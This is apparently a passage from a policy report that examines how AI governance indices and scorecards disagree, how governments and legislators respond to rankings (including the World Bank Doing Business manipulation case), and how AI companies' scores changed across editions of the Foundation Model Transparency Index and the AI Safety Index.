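- Tortoise Media and Stanford: 0.88
- Tortoise Media and the OECD: 0.05
- Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI: −0.44

The Oxford and IMF indices each cover more than 170 countries, rich and poor, while Stanford's covers 36. Two raters can easily agree that Denmark is better prepared for AI than Chad, and a sample that broad contains many such comparisons. Levy Yeyati warns that correlations from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The editions also date from different years between 2023 and 2025.

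Differences in what the indices are meant to measure explain only part of their disagreement. When Levy Yeyati compared just the innovation and research parts of six indices, the average correlation was only 0.58. The indices agreed less on governance, which is closest to the subject of AI laws and where good rules are harder to count than research papers and patents. The 30 correlations in the paper's governance table that pair measures from different indices average about 0.36, though this figure is rough because some of the measures overlap.

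The same country can look like a leader or a laggard:

| Index | Countries | Estonia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise Media | 83 | 32nd | 2nd | 10th |
| Stanford | 36 | 32nd | 2nd | 4th |
| Oxford Insights | 183 | 21st | 23rd | 45th |
| OECD | 44 | 2nd | 11th | 25th |
| IMF | 191 | 5th | 29th | 65th |
| AGILE | 40 | not ranked | 1st | 34th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 6th | 32nd | 25th |

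Levy Yeyati measures disagreement by the gap between a country's best and worst rank, which is 61 places for India. This exaggerates some disagreements and hides others, because the indexes cover different numbers of countries. India's lowest rank, 65th on the IMF index, is in the top 35% of the countries ranked there, while its 34th place on AGILE is in the bottom fifth.

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), produced at research institutes in Beijing, ranks China first. China leads the United States by 70.1 to 69.9, a gap too small to mean much. A Chinese index of AI governance that puts China first needs outside support more than one that puts Norway first, although the publisher's location doesn't prove bias. Stanford and Tortoise also rank China highly, but for research and industry.

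### The United States on two indices

The latest Oxford Insights index, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on how far their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". It uses 69 indicators, including computing power, skills, public services and governance. The United States comes first, which Iida and colleagues attribute to its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure.

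The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, instead rates how well national AI policies align with democratic values. Its index, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), uses 12 metrics, such as whether a country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles and whether it lets the public take part in making policy. The 2026 edition puts 90 countries into five tiers. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) reports that the United States has dropped to the third tier. Rotenberg, who founded CAIDP, cites the Trump administration's withdrawal from international AI commitments and its repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

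Both placements can be right, because a country can repeal an executive order and keep its data centres, or build more of them without giving the public a say in policy. It would be a mistake to quote either placement as a judgement of American AI safety law. Canada, for example, is in CAIDP's top tier even though its proposed AI act failed to pass, and Rotenberg attributes its place to existing strengths such as privacy law.

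CAIDP's scorecard also partly measures support for CAIDP's own campaign. One of its 12 metrics is whether a country has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which CAIDP helped draft and lobbied for. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for endorsing its superintelligence statement.

China's rank can change a lot with the question behind an index. It rose from 23rd to 8th on the Oxford index in a year, but Oxford Insights had replaced its old question, which was about using AI in public services, so some of the rise may come from the new method. The rank also changed within weeks. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported China in sixth place in December, and the January version of the index, which replaced the first release, puts it eighth. CAIDP places China in its fourth tier. Another governance index, released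 at the 2026 World AI Conference, ranks it second in the world, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

State laws make a national score even harder to interpret. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reported that the United States ranked in the middle of an annual report on democratic and human-rights AI policy, and that this may be due to state lawmaking. If so, California's laws could be raising the US score even though the federal government is trying to override them.

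## How scores influence lawmakers and governments

Most scorecard publishers want to change what they measure. EPIC wants legislators to write better bills, and the Alliance for Secure AI wants to reward states for enacting protections. If they succeed, the meaning of a score may change, because a legislature can read the rubric and write a law to fit it.

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in monetary policy in 1975. A statistical pattern tends to collapse, he observed, once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen. If the goal is less risk from AI and the metric is a law's score, they look like this:

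- Regressional: every score contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. A bill may top a list of 1,000 partly because its coder read a vague clause generously.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores can fail at extreme ones. Broader incident reporting probably helps up to a point, but a law that required a report on every malfunction could bury the officials who read them.
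- Causal: a score can go with safety without producing it. States with many AI laws may also employ more experts, and the experts may be what protects people. A state that copies the laws and hires nobody gets only the score.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the metric. A company that wants weak rules could hand a legislator a draft that mentions every item in a rubric and binds nobody.

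Regressional error is unavoidable, because no metric is exact, but it is often mild. Suppose the true strength of bills averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and coding errors also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow the normal bell curve, a bill that scores 80 has an expected strength of

50 + (80 − 50) × 10² / (10² + 10²) = 65.

The bill is probably still well above average, though not by as much as its score suggests.

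*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of Goodhart's law depends on how common very large errors are. The effect is weak when errors follow a bell curve, but if huge errors are common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the highest scorers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a scale that stops at 100, but coding laws does produce some large errors. A coder who misses an exemption that cancels a whole duty could be wrong by half the scale. A lawyer should therefore reread the top-ranked bills first.

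### Gaming and improvement

A response to a scorecard can raise the score, the protection that people get, both or neither. Suppose a scorecard gives a point for requiring independent audits of AI developers:

| What a state does | Score | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Requires audits and pays officials to act on the findings | Rises | Rises |
| Requires audits but lets developers decide what auditors see | Rises | Hardly changes |
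| Requires audits and pays for them by cutting its incident investigators | Rises | May fall |
| Hires more incident investigators and requires no audits | Stays the same | Rises |

A sponsor who lets developers decide what auditors see is gaming the scorecard, at least if the sponsor knows the audits will be useless. Legislators who cut the investigators may have made an honest mistake by taking the scorecard as a guide to what matters. This kind of mistake could do more damage than gaming, and it is harder to spot because nobody is trying to cheat.

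EPIC published its scorecard partly so that legislators would write bills to match it. This isn't gaming in itself, since matching a good checklist should improve a bill. A useful test for gaming is whether a change would still be worth making if nobody scored the bill.

### Which votes count

Lawmakers can respond to scores too, but a score has to capture their views before anyone can tell whether it changed them. According to *More Than a Score* (2018), the liberal Americans for Democratic Action and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action, both founded in the mid-20th century, did much to create the modern scorecard format. They reduced detailed tables of votes to a single percentage, the share of selected votes on which a lawmaker voted "right". That percentage depends heavily on which votes the group selects.

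Groups often prefer to score close votes, where a few lawmakers can decide the outcome. A scorecard made up of close votes makes a legislature look more divided than it is, an effect the political scientist James Snyder called "artificial extremism" in 1992.

Imagine 100 legislators in a line, from number 1, who most wants to leave AI alone, to number 100, who most wants to regulate it. On each bill, everyone above some point in the line votes yes. One group scores five varied votes, with dividing points at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another scores five close votes, with dividing points at 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54. The same legislators get these scores:

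| Score | Legislators, varied votes | Legislators, close votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 46 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 |
| 40% | 20 | 2 |
| 60% | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 46 |

With close votes, 92 of the 100 legislators look like extremists. Legislators 46 and 55 are only nine places apart but score 0% and 100%, while legislators 55 and 100 get the same score.

A lopsided vote does little to distinguish lawmakers on a scorecard. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it. A scorecard that counts this vote gives the other 99 senators identical credit, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium.

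The statistical influence of a yes-or-no vote depends on its variance, p × (1 − p), where p is the share voting yes. The variance is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 for a 99–1 vote, or about 4% as much. The 99–1 vote is also a poor guide to what senators would do next time, because some of the 99 may object to any federal override of state laws, while others may have disliked only that version. Members of both chambers have since drafted new preemption bills, and a vote on one of those would probably distinguish the two groups.

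Kisaalita argues in *Pick Your Poison* that choosing votes carefully can give a more accurate picture of where lawmakers stand, including on a single issue. Selection becomes a problem when groups choose votes for partisan or otherwise unsound reasons. A publisher of an AI scorecard could reduce suspicion by announcing its selection rule at the start of a session, before it knows how lawmakers will vote. It could then include both close and lopsided votes, although Congress holds so few votes on AI that there may not be enough to choose from.

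### Points for speeches and signatures

Scorecards can make up for the shortage of votes by also scoring what senators sponsor and say, as OpenPolicy AI does. This could distinguish a senator who argued for the moratorium and then voted to remove it from one who opposed it throughout. OpenPolicy AI also promises to link every score to a specific vote or quotation.

But a senator risks less by making a statement than by voting, and senators who like publicity make more statements. The method also covers much more than safety. It lists five indicators under each of its five principles, and only one principle is mainly about whether AI is robust, secure and safe. The others include rural access to AI, small businesses' use of it and its effect on the environment. Unless the weights heavily favour safety, a senator could score well while taking little interest in dangerous models.

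Heritage Action (2026), the advocacy partner of the conservative Heritage Foundation, scores members of the current Congress on twelve key votes and on whether they co-sponsor eight bills it wants them to support. It tells members that they can improve their current scores by co-sponsoring these bills. The scorecard isn't specifically about AI, but a group that cares about AI could easily copy the design.

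If all 20 items count equally, a member who voted the group's way all 12 times but co-sponsored none of the eight bills would score 60%. A member who voted its way only six times but co-sponsored all eight bills would score 70%, and would look more loyal despite having opposed the group on half the votes.

A score that combines votes and signatures measures both what lawmakers believe and how willing they are to do what the group asks. That may be fine for Heritage Action, since signatures help show support for a bill and commit members publicly. It is a drawback for a voter who wants to know how a lawmaker will act when a vote is close. A publisher could serve both by reporting votes and signatures separately.

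### Do scorecards change votes?

Heritage Action says that Washington works best when politicians know their constituents are watching. That is plausible, but its announcement gives no evidence that the scorecard changed anyone's vote. A close match between scores and later votes would not be evidence either, because lawmakers who agree with a group would vote its way anyway. A good test would compare votes that a group had announced it would score with similar votes that it had not, ideally with the announced votes chosen at random.

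The pressure is also supposed to come from voters, so it depends on voters reading the ratings correctly. Kaufman and Lenz question whether they do. In their example, a voter who favours redistribution learns that Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group, has rated her representative at 100%. She should now support the representative less.

AI scorecards are even harder for voters to interpret, because voters can't tell from the names "R Street" and "EPIC" which group opposes frontier AI laws and which wants far more regulation. A voter who hears only that a senator got top marks on AI might reward the senator for positions the voter dislikes. Lawmakers who understand this have less reason to fear a bad score and more reason to advertise any good one.

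### How governments chased a World Bank ranking

The evidence on governments is much better, thanks mainly to the World Bank's *Doing Business* project. The Bank began publishing its data on business rules in the early 2000s, named the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country it covered from 2006. A Bank staff paper explained the appeal of a single rank by comparing it to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

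Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, used several methods to find out whether governments were trying to raise their place in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. They found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials, from 26 countries, on the ranking. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a target. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Russia planned to go from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Rwanda also cited a specific *Doing Business* indicator in its formal poverty-reduction strategy for 2008–12, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

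More than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared them with other countries between 2007 and 2014:

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Countries with committees passed more reforms, and the last row shows that they also gained almost twice as many places per reform. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that those countries chose reforms strategically. That is probably right, although governments keen on reform may be more likely to set up committees, and the committees may have helped them pass bigger reforms.

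The researchers tested the effect of publishing the ranks by looking for a change in 2006 in four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries. Their model adjusted for national income, growth, type of government and World Bank loans. All four measures improved after 2006, but they had already been improving. After the researchers allowed for a steady trend, only the cost of starting a business and the number of procedures still showed a drop linked to the ranking, of about 5% and 2% respectively. Neither drop was quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which would make any effect harder to detect.

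An experiment gave clearer evidence of why governments might care about their rankings. Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same four facts about growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th on *Doing Business*, and others that it ranked 130th.

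Those who saw the rank of 30 were more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. But they were hardly more willing than people who saw no rank at all, and the difference of 0.15 could easily be chance. The bad rank did nearly all the work. (Real investors have far more than five facts to go on, so the effect outside the experiment is probably smaller.)

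Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister in 2014, promised to lift the country from around 130th place in the Bank's ranking into the top 50, and later the top 30. His officials drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly, and the government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states on a 98-point plan. Modi's party governed seven of the top ten states in one edition, and his finance minister used the low rank of Bihar, an opposition-run state, against its leader in an election campaign.

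It is hard to say how many of these reforms were improvements. Doshi and colleagues call the Indian reforms symbolic, but they do not judge the quality of the reforms that the ranking inspired. One-day registration is useful to anyone who actually gets it in a day, but the times firms reported often bore little relation to the legal ones. Trade unions and the UN's labour agency also complained that the index left out the effects of deregulation on workers, and the Bank eventually removed its labour measures from the ranking.

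AI scorecards probably influence governments less than *Doing Business* did, at least for now. A poor *Doing Business* rank could deter investors, and a US aid agency used some of the indicators to decide which countries to fund. A US state that scores badly on AI risks a little unfavorable press. If companies or federal agencies began to use the scores, states would have much more reason to try to raise them.

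### How the ranking ended

Governments' interest in the ranking also put pressure on the people who compiled it, as Campbell's law predicts. This close relative of Goodhart's law holds that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures".

In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported its findings. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe what happened in October 2017, when the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. The draft ranking had China falling from 78th to 85th. Senior managers wanted a better result, and staff tried several ways to produce one:

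1. They added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Managers rejected this for political reasons.
2. They considered using whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, in place of an average. That would have helped other countries too.
3. They searched for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them.

The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. One change depended on how staff interpreted a Chinese law on secured loans. They had originally decided that it did not deserve full credit, but then gave it more. A manager said the law was an ideal choice because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had one like it, so no other country's score would change.

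AI laws have many provisions that could reasonably be scored in more than one way. For example, Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a safety audit. A publisher under pressure from a donor or a governor could settle such questions in a friend's favour, and each decision would look defensible. Publishing the coding rules, and the date and reason for every change, would make this harder.

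China's case also shows a weakness of ranks as an incentive. Its score had improved that year before anyone altered the data, but it was going to fall seven places because similar countries had improved more. A government that reforms and still falls in the ranking may conclude that lobbying the publisher is more effective than further reform.

The investigators also found problems in the 2020 edition. A senior manager had staff raise Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. The same manager had three of Azerbaijan's reforms left out, overruling the staff who had credited them. Many employees said the Bank had a conflict of interest because it sold advice to governments, including advice on how to improve their ranking. Machen and colleagues did not find that any government had acted improperly.

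The World Bank paused its *Doing Business* report after staff raised concerns in June 2020, and announced on 16 September 2021 that it was ending the report (World Bank, 2021).

Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. According to the World Bank's *B-READY reports* page, it considers the interests of workers, consumers and the environment as well as those of individual firms. It covers rules, public services and how efficiently things work in practice. Inquirer Business' *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings* reported that the Bank would survey business owners and managers and publish its raw data and calculations. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and look for suspicious changes.

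The Bank also plays down ranks. "We actually don't even use the word rank in the report," Norman Loayza, who directs the Bank's work on global indicators, said in an interview that ThePrint published. The Inquirer headline uses the word, which suggests that journalists will use it anyway. Writers in Asia Times mention the criticism that the report is just a more fragmented ranking, harder to interpret and built on the same investor-friendly assumptions.

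When China led an earlier effort to remove the ranks from *Doing Business*, the economist Steve Hanke objected that this would destroy the report's usefulness as a policy tool. He was probably right that governments respond more to a number their rivals can quote than to a table of 1,200 indicators. But this attention, which makes ranks useful for promoting reform, also makes them worth manipulating.

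### AI rankings as national targets

Some governments have set targets for their place in AI rankings. Türkiye's national AI strategy for 2021–2025 included the goal of reaching the top 20 in international AI indices. In 2021, Vietnam also adopted a strategy that aimed to place it among the top 50 countries in AI research and application by 2030. Chatham House, a British think tank, observes that many states have made rising in the rankings a matter of policy.

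A target like this is only as good as the index behind it. Chatham House criticised an earlier version of the Oxford Insights index that gave equal weight to ten indicators, including whether a country had an AI strategy and the share of its people who used the internet. If the index put both on a scale from 0 to 1, publishing a strategy would raise a country's score as much as getting its entire population online. A government that wanted a higher score quickly would probably publish a strategy.

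Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, makes a broader criticism, that global rankings push AI policy towards economic competitiveness. The argument has three steps:

1. New indices need credibility and data, so they borrow both from established ones. Three older rankings, of competitiveness, innovation and talent, took 87% of their data from the same ten organizations, and the newer AI rankings draw on many of those sources.
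2. The borrowed data measure what the older indices cared about, such as skills, infrastructure and innovation. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Oxford Insights index that Erkkilä examined were specific to AI.
3. Governments that take the rankings as a guide therefore see AI as a race for talent and investment, and pay less attention to ethics or international regulation.

The first two steps are well supported, because anyone can check where an index gets its data. The third is less certain. Erkkilä studied the indices and their accompanying reports, but did not measure whether governments changed their policies in response. Governments already had plenty of reasons to want a strong AI industry before anyone ranked them on it. Oxford Insights has also changed its index considerably since Erkkilä's study.

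Still, *Doing Business* makes the third step more believable. Its indicators rewarded cheaper and faster procedures, and governments tried to provide them. A government that wants to enter the top 20 of an AI index that mostly measures skills, computing power and research has little reason to pass a law like SB 53, and might hesitate if it thought the law would drive developers away. An index that gave points for safety laws would give governments a reason to pass them, but it would have all the problems of counting laws.

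### Are AI bills written for points?

Legislators copy from each other and from outside groups. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, measured this copying in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI introduced between January 2023 and April 2025. The study looked for language from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt.

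A program split each text into sentences and compared every sentence of at least ten words with those in the model, allowing for small edits. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or better. The results were:

| Model bill | Written or promoted by | Highly similar bills |
|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 |
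| Workday model bill | Workday, a human resources company (reportedly) | 9 |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council | 4 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, resemble one of the three model bills tested. The true amount of borrowing must be higher, because the method misses bills that reword a borrowed idea and the study covered only three models. Similarity also doesn't show who copied whom. Four of the 12 bills that resemble the Online Civil Rights Act date from 2023, but the Lawyers' Committee released that model bill only in December of that year. The committee may have borrowed from earlier bills, or sponsors may have amended theirs later, since the study used the latest version of each.

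A bill can score well because its sponsor wrote it to earn points or because the sponsor copied a model bill, perhaps because staff were short of time or the sponsor trusted the group that wrote the model. An outsider may not be able to tell which happened. For example, EPIC names the Lawyers' Committee's model bill as one of the sources for its scorecard, so a bill copied from that model should score fairly well on EPIC's rubric even if its sponsor has never heard of EPIC. A scorecard's publisher who saw such bills scoring well might wrongly take credit for them.

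Pham and colleagues' method could be adapted to detect writing for points, although they were not looking for it and their results are not evidence that anyone does it. A researcher could compare bills with a rubric's text instead of a model bill, and check whether the rubric's distinctive phrases became more common after its release. EPIC released its scorecard in June 2024, so researchers could compare bills from before and after that date. Drafters might be tempted to write for Stanford's formula, because a tenth of the score depends on using the right keywords.

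Amendments would distinguish gaming from improvement better than wording alone, because a sponsor who sincerely agrees with EPIC might borrow its phrases too. Sponsors were probably writing for the score if they added provisions that earn points but neglected equally useful ones that don't, such as enforcement funding when the rubric ignores budgets. A cluster of bills just above the boundary for a better grade would also suggest gaming. For *Doing Business*, the equivalent clue was that countries with reform committees gained more places for each reform, and finding it took years of published rankings.

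## How scores influence AI companies

Companies should be easier to study than legislatures, because a company can change a policy in a week, and two scorecards have now graded some of the same AI developers several times. A grade has no force of its own, however. It changes a company only if someone the company cares about acts on it, and each route would leave its own kind of evidence:

| Route | How a grade could matter | Evidence that it does |
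|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Executives want to avoid bad press | Managers cite the grade in interviews or internal messages |
| Recruitment | Researchers avoid employers with bad grades | Applications fall after a bad grade, but not at rivals whose grades held steady |
| Investors | Funds avoid companies with bad grades | Investment terms mention the grade, or share prices move when it comes out |
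| Customers | Buyers require a minimum grade | Tenders and contracts refer to it |
| Regulators | Officials copy the rubric into rules | Legal text matches the rubric and appeared after it |

The public evidence on these routes is thin. On reputation, Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies, citing the fact that more than half of them now answer it. There is stronger evidence from Ranking Digital Rights, an older ranking of technology companies on privacy and free expression. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a researcher named Kogen read that ranking's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies.

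Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what AI developers disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68 out of 100, against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. This might be because business customers demand more paperwork, but nobody has shown that they look at the index.

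The clearest evidence is of influence on regulators. Wan and colleagues say that the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress drew on the index's first edition. The index has also borrowed from regulators, matching its 2025 questions on training data to a template from the EU's AI Office. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's code of practice. A close match between a rubric and a rule therefore doesn't show which came first.

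### Polluters and law schools

Research on other ratings is a better guide to how AI companies will respond to scores. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used the ESG rater KLD's decision to extend its environmental ratings to more firms. The added firms had done nothing to trigger a rating, so the expansion was somewhat like an experiment. An early version of the study, *Shamed and Able*, covered more than 650 US firms.

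Firms with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to a summary in Chicago Booth Review (2015). The largest improvements came from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply. Some of the effect may be due to chance, since a firm rated poorly after an unusually dirty year will probably have lower emissions the next year even if it changes nothing.

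Good ratings may even do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that favourable ratings led firms to do worse afterwards. In the experiment with investors on the *Doing Business* ranking, nearly all of the effect came from the bad rank. AI companies may also respond more to bad scores than to good ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 on the 2025 transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom but see little reward for reaching the top.

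Ratings can also affect unrated firms. Later research on KLD found that unrated manufacturers cut their emissions as more of their peers received ratings, though only in highly regulated industries. If the same happens in AI, comparing graded and ungraded companies would understate the grades' effect.

Law schools are a less encouraging example. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how US law schools reacted to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, in research that included more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators. Most educators resent the rankings, but *rating the rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) explains that schools can't ignore their effect on applicants, alumni and employers. A rise in rank could bring champagne and bonuses, while a fall could lead to emergency meetings and fear for people's jobs.

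Some law schools improved their numbers without improving the education. For years the ranking counted only full-time students' test scores, so some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes. Schools could also count a graduate working in a beauty salon as employed, just like one at a law firm, until *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association tightened the rules. Interviews can show that deans acted because of the ranking, but are a poor guide to how much students lost.

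The two cases differ in what the score rewarded. Cutting emissions benefits the neighbours even if a manager does it only for the rating, but raising the median test score doesn't help students learn law. AI scorecards mostly reward documents, which are more like the test scores.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer discloses how much computing power it used for training. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage companies to share more. The average score then rose by 21 points and fell by 17:

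| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who gathered the evidence | The index's researchers | The companies | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 |

Most of the rise came from companies telling the public new things. In 2024, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions on average. If every new disclosure earned a point, the average score without them would have been 58 − 16.6 = 41.4, about 4 points above the 2023 average. Those 4 points could come from the different mix of companies or from answers that the researchers missed the first time.

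The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because companies made them in reports they wrote for it. This is the best evidence so far that a scorecard has changed what AI companies do. But a company can disclose its energy use without reducing it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points between the two editions although the index scored the same model both times. OpenAI, also scored twice on the same model, gained one point.

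The fall in 2025 looks much smaller once the comparison is fair:

- All companies: from 58 to 41, a fall of 17 points.
- The nine companies in both editions: from 55 to 49, a fall of 6.
- The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times: from 56 to 54, a fall of 2.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. The gap may exist because companies that decline to write a report are more secretive. To check, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six questions about information that is public by nature, such as terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6, and the others scored 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so a good part of the overall difference probably comes from information that outsiders couldn't find.

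Even the 2-point fall is hard to interpret, because the questions became stricter. Developers used to get credit for saying that a model can generate text, but the new rubric requires them to say which abilities they specifically trained it to have. A company could therefore lose points while disclosing as much as before. Some companies' scores also changed much more than the average, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

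Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its provider of computing power, but neither company released that information in 2025. The share of companies that wrote reports when the researchers approached them also fell, from 14 of 19 in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. More companies would presumably have made time if they had been as worried about their scores as they were in 2024.

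### Documentation or openness?

Critics predicted from the start that the index would create a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies would hire people to write a document for every item. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) made this prediction in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. By their count, giving outsiders the model and its training data was worth only 3 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although they thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model.

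The critics had a stake in the result. Some had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model that lost points for lacking things that only a commercial service would need, such as a policy on handling users' data.

In messages quoted in the critique, the index's researchers replied that developers who release their model's weights earn points on six questions. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though its weights were secret. The researchers can also defend the index by noting that developers of open models led the 2023 results, as *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* points out.

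The 2025 edition dealt with some of the complaints. A test now counts as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts, and a company that doesn't know its energy use can earn the point by naming the supplier that does. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics, reviewed the new questions. But Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 that year without releasing its model weights, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs and averaged 30. Wan and colleagues reasonably treat openness and transparency as different things, so anyone who wants to know whether outsiders can examine a model for themselves still needs a different score.

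### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies four times:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
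| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The three leading companies' scores rose during 2025 and then stopped rising. Z.ai went from a D to an F and back to a D within a year, probably more because the evidence and grading changed than because the company did.

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have. OpenAI appears to have done so in October 2024, two months before the first edition of the institute's index. It also had a more pressing reason than a grade, because in May reporters had revealed that the company made departing employees choose between promising not to criticise it and risking their shares. Anthropic published later, so the index may have influenced its decision.

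The top four companies backed away from their promises to pause, the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute wanted. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals, according to the institute. Anthropic still got the highest grade, the same C+ as before. If the grades were meant to deter this kind of retreat, they were too weak to outweigh competition between developers.

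A company can also stop cooperating. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Not answering may have lowered the grade, or xAI may have expected a bad grade and seen no point in helping. Mistral objected to the method instead, telling Axios that the report penalises open models. The polluters in Chatterji and Toffel's study had more reason to improve, because investors used KLD's ratings to choose which companies to avoid. Nobody has yet shown that investors use the institute's grades that way.

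### Did the grade cause the change?

Companies have made several changes that scorecards reward, but most have another plausible cause:

| Change | Link to a scorecard | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose new facts about their models in 2024 | They wrote them in reports for the transparency index | Hardly any |
| Anthropic publishes its whistleblowing policy | The Future of Life Institute had called for it | SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026 |
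| Google DeepMind adds manipulation to the risks in its safety framework | The institute lists this as progress | The EU's code of practice names the same risk |
| Five companies publish or expand safety frameworks | The institute grades them | SB 53 requires frameworks, and EU enforcement began in August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU. All five companies that have published a framework are American, and the four that haven't are Chinese or French. This fits the idea that American law matters more than the grades, but American law can't be the whole explanation, because several of the five had frameworks before SB 53 passed.

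Practices that earn credit on a scorecard but that no law specifically requires can help separate the effect of scores from the effect of laws. One example is human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm. The institute's index gives credit for these trials, and none of the three state laws specifically requires them. No company ran one for the models graded in 2026. This suggests that grades have little effect by themselves, but the trials are expensive, and grades might still lead companies to make cheaper changes.

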